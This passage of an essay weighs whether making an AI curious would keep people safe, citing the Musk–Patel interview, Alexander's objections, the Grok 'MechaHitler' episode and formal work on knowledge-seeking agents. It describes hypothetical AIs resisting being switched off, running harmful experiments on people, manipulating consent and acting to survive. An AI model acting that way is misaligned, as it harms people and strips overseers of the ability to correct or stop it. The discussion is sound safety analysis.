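Musk's best reply is that people use very few resources. When Patel asked him why a curious AI wouldn't find its own robots more interesting than humans, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would make room for only slightly more robots, all much the same, and would lose the information associated with humanity. In the same interview he estimated that the Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If an AI already had all the rest, taking the Earth's share would increase its supply by one part in two billion, which would be worth less to it than people unless it found them very uninteresting.

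This argument works for an AI that has already spread through the solar system. Before then, its factories and power stations would be on Earth, and it would compete with people for land and electricity. If it harmed people during that time, its later wealth would come too late to help them.

Another reply is that some researchers study animals without cutting them up. A primatologist who wants to know how wild gorillas raise their young has to leave them in the wild, because captivity would change their behaviour. An AI that wanted to know what humanity would do if left to itself would have the same reason not to interfere. A simulation would be a good substitute only if it were accurate, and perhaps nothing much simpler than a real civilisation would be accurate enough.

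But primatologists don't usually stop gorillas from fighting, and an AI that wanted undisturbed people might not cure their diseases. Musk brought up the protected zones humans have created for chimpanzees. When Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for, Musk said he thought xAI's model, Grok, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. If Grok needs that instruction, curiosity alone isn't enough to make it care about expanding human civilisation.

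A third reason for the AI to preserve people is that it couldn't undo their extinction. It can't know what questions it will have in a thousand years, and it might need living humans to answer some of them. This is a good reason to keep some people, or at least frozen embryos and detailed records, but not to keep all 8 billion or to give them good lives.

### Which kind of curiosity?

These arguments assume that developers could make an AI curious in the way they intended, which Alexander doubts. Suppose a company rewards an AI for everything it does that looks curious. The AI discovers lost Maya cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and everyone is pleased. But it might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to learn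 about.

In another of Alexander's examples, an AI is curious about everything that exists but not about what doesn't exist yet. It might stop people from having children, because children would only make the world harder for it to understand.

He also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would give the highest score to something people find very dull. By some measures of complexity, random noise is more complex than a person, so an AI that valued complexity might replace people with noise. This objection applies only to some measures. An agent rewarded for information gain loses interest in a noisy television once it knows how the television works. Still, that agent has no special liking for people, and an unexplored cave might interest it more than a city it already understood.

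Yudkowsky and Soares think xAI's experience supports these doubts. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk later complained that Grok had been too eager to please.

The episode is good evidence that xAI could not reliably control its model with written instructions. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction did not mention curiosity and a person can be truthful without being curious.

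Caring about truth also doesn't make someone good. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while serving those governments. Musk replied that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be true of many of them, but believing in the system wouldn't have made their physics any worse.

### Curiosity as one value among several

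Alexander would admire an AI that wanted to understand the universe, as long as this was not the whole plan for making it safe. Most curious people have other values too. A doctor may badly want to know how an untreated disease develops, but she still treats her patients.

The way an AI combines its goals matters as much as which goals it has. Suppose an AI gains one point for each discovery and loses 1,000 points for each person it harms. An experiment that harmed ten people but led to 20,000 discoveries would earn it a net 10,000 points. As the AI got better at designing experiments, it would find more harmful ones that earned points overall.

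Ethical rules for medical research require researchers to get their volunteers' consent, even when the results would be fascinating. An AI with a rule like this would choose only among experiments that people had agreed to, however curious it was. The rule would have to be well written, since an AI that wanted an answer badly enough might look for ways to talk people into consenting.

If an AI had such a mixture of goals, people would be safe mainly because of its other values. Curiosity might still help a well-meaning AI avoid mistakes, by leading it to find out what people really want. But an AI that cared about people would have a reason to find that out anyway, as a means of helping them.

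Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose ultimate goal was to satisfy its curiosity would have no reason to obey. An obedient AI gives a lot of power to whoever gives the orders, which Alexander thinks Musk is trying to avoid. But Alexander argues that Musk would still be choosing the curious AI's goal, and couldn't undo that choice.

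### Agents that want only knowledge

Theorists have worked out how an agent would behave if its only goal were knowledge. Laurent Orseau's 2011 paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents the first such design, a variation on AIXI, the idealised agent that seeks external rewards. Orseau's agent needs no rewards or teacher, because it aims only to explore its world completely.

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. If nothing in these worlds is random, each observation rules out the worlds in which something else would have happened. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds and two buttons. The first button rings a bell in four of the worlds, so pressing it rules out four worlds whether or not the bell rings, which is a gain of one bit. The second button rings a bell in only one world, so pressing it gains 0.54 bits on average. An agent with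 time for only one press therefore chooses the first.

Orseau proved that, for some ways of weighing the near future against the distant future, the agent's behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible by its own standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation, so they can concentrate on exploring. Unlike the AI that wanted the best cheesecake, which eventually stopped experimenting and started eating, Orseau's agent would have no other goal to turn to.

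*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the design to worlds with randomness. Its agent values information gain, so it doesn't treat noise as information. The paper also proves that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it can't escape.

The first of these results is reassuring only if the agent can predict the outcome of a cruel experiment from other evidence, and so doesn't need to carry it out. Otherwise the experiment would still be informative, and the agent would have a reason to do it.

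The agent avoids traps because they would stop it from learning. Suppose it could gain 3 bits by entering a cave it could never leave, and 20 bits by exploring the world outside. An agent with plenty of time would explore outside first and enter the cave last, if at all. Similarly, it would avoid destroying people while it expected to learn more by keeping them alive, but that could change once it understood them well.

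Being switched off would be another trap for the agent, since it would learn nothing afterwards. If it understood this, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct.

These results are about ideal agents with unlimited computing power, which no real AI could have, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a real AI would learn. They are still a good way to see what it would pursue given its goal, which includes no concern for people.

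### Would it deceive itself?

An AI that wanted knowledge might be satisfied with the illusion of it. Mark Ring and Orseau considered this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by imagining an agent with a "delusion box", which lets it replace what reaches its senses with anything it likes.

| What the agent wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Gives itself the highest possible reward |
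| To reach a particular goal | Makes it look as if it has reached the goal |
| To predict correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Loses interest once it understands the box |

The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box. It would be choosing its own observations, so it would already know what it was about to see and would learn nothing.

This argument assumes that the agent can foresee everything the box will show. But a real AI could fill the box with a simulated world too complicated to predict, and might then find the simulation as absorbing as reality. Byrnes has a similar fear, that a curious AI could spend eternity studying the patterns of Rule 110.

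If a real AI behaved like the ideal one, people could be more confident that it was studying the real world. An AI that wanted to know why a bridge collapsed would examine the bridge instead of inventing a satisfying explanation. But this wouldn't make it safer for people in its way. An agent that retreated into its delusion box might bother them less, though not necessarily, since it would want to protect the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the reward-seeking agent would behave as if its only aim were to survive.

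### The danger of trying everything

Exploration can also be dangerous for an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines reward-seeking agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that their performance eventually approaches the best possible in any computable world.

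To meet the guarantee, the agent can never stop exploring. However much it has seen, there is always some possible world in which an action that failed before would now bring a great reward. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must keep trying everything.

Some of the things such an AI tries will be dangerous. If it has a 1 per cent chance of doing something fatal in each round of exploration, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500.

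Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent can no longer bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", because in a world like ours an agent would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to harm itself. The term wouldn't suit a program that only plays chess, even though that program can't destroy itself either.

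The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven", where it is guaranteed almost the highest possible reward forever and so could safely stop exploring. Even without this assumption, the conclusion holds for every agent of this kind that researchers had designed by then.

The event could also be human extinction. An agent with this guarantee would eventually either cause it or become unable to, so developers shouldn't demand the guarantee. But "eventually" might mean billions of years, and no AI in use today has this guarantee.

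Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious agent that explores only by letting a human mentor take over, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. Because of this caution, the agent is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as the mentor, but not to achieve the best possible performance. It may never discover anything that would require an action the mentor would never take.

The theorem does not apply directly to agents that want only knowledge. Such an agent would stay away from a cliff if it expected to learn more by staying alive, so it might take better care of itself than an agent that had to keep trying everything. But it would have no similar reason to take care of people who had nothing left to teach it.

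### Everything except novelty

An AI could also fail people by caring too little about novelty. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Everyone in that future might be happy, but most of us would think it had lost nearly everything worthwhile.

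Suppose an AI has to fill 1,000 days and can choose from 1,000 kinds of day, with scores spread evenly from 50 to 100. If it doesn't care about novelty, it chooses the best day every time, for a total of 100,000. But suppose people value each repetition of a day half as much as the time before. By their standard, the AI's plan is worth just under 200, while one day of each kind would be worth 75,000. The AI loses more than 99 per cent of what it could have achieved because it left out one value.

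The loss is so large because the AI controls every day. If a travel website had this fault and recommended the same excellent beach every summer, its customers would go somewhere else.

The thought experiment shows that an AI can share almost all our values and still produce a future that we would consider almost worthless, so we can't assume that an AI with 95 per cent of our values would produce a future 95 per cent as good. The thought experiment doesn't show that developers are likely to leave out this value, or that leaving out any other would do as much damage, since someone with no sense of humour, for example, can still have a good life.

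The size of the loss also depends on how much repetition reduces a joy's value. In the example, each repetition was worth half as much as the last. Someone who thinks a joy counts just as much the thousandth time, as long as it feels the same, would see no loss.

Removing just one value is also hard. Deepening a friendship and raising a child both take years, so an AI that cared about these things would have to repeat something much longer than a moment, such as an entire life. If it gave the same excellent 90-year life to people on a billion planets, none of them would be bored, because each would live it only once. Whether anything would be missing depends on whether variety matters even when nobody experiences it.

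An AI with almost all our values would presumably also care about people's choices. People who were tired of the best day would ask for a different one. The AI could keep repeating it only by overruling them or taking away their boredom, and either would conflict with its respect for their choices. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI might instead create new people who would never ask for a change. Respect for existing people's choices would not rule that out, so the AI would also need a view about what kinds of people to create.

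An AI doesn't need to enjoy novelty or knowledge itself for people to have variety. A mother who finds trains dull can still take her son to a railway museum because he loves it. But an extremely curious AI might make people live through the same day a thousand times just to see how the repetition affected them.
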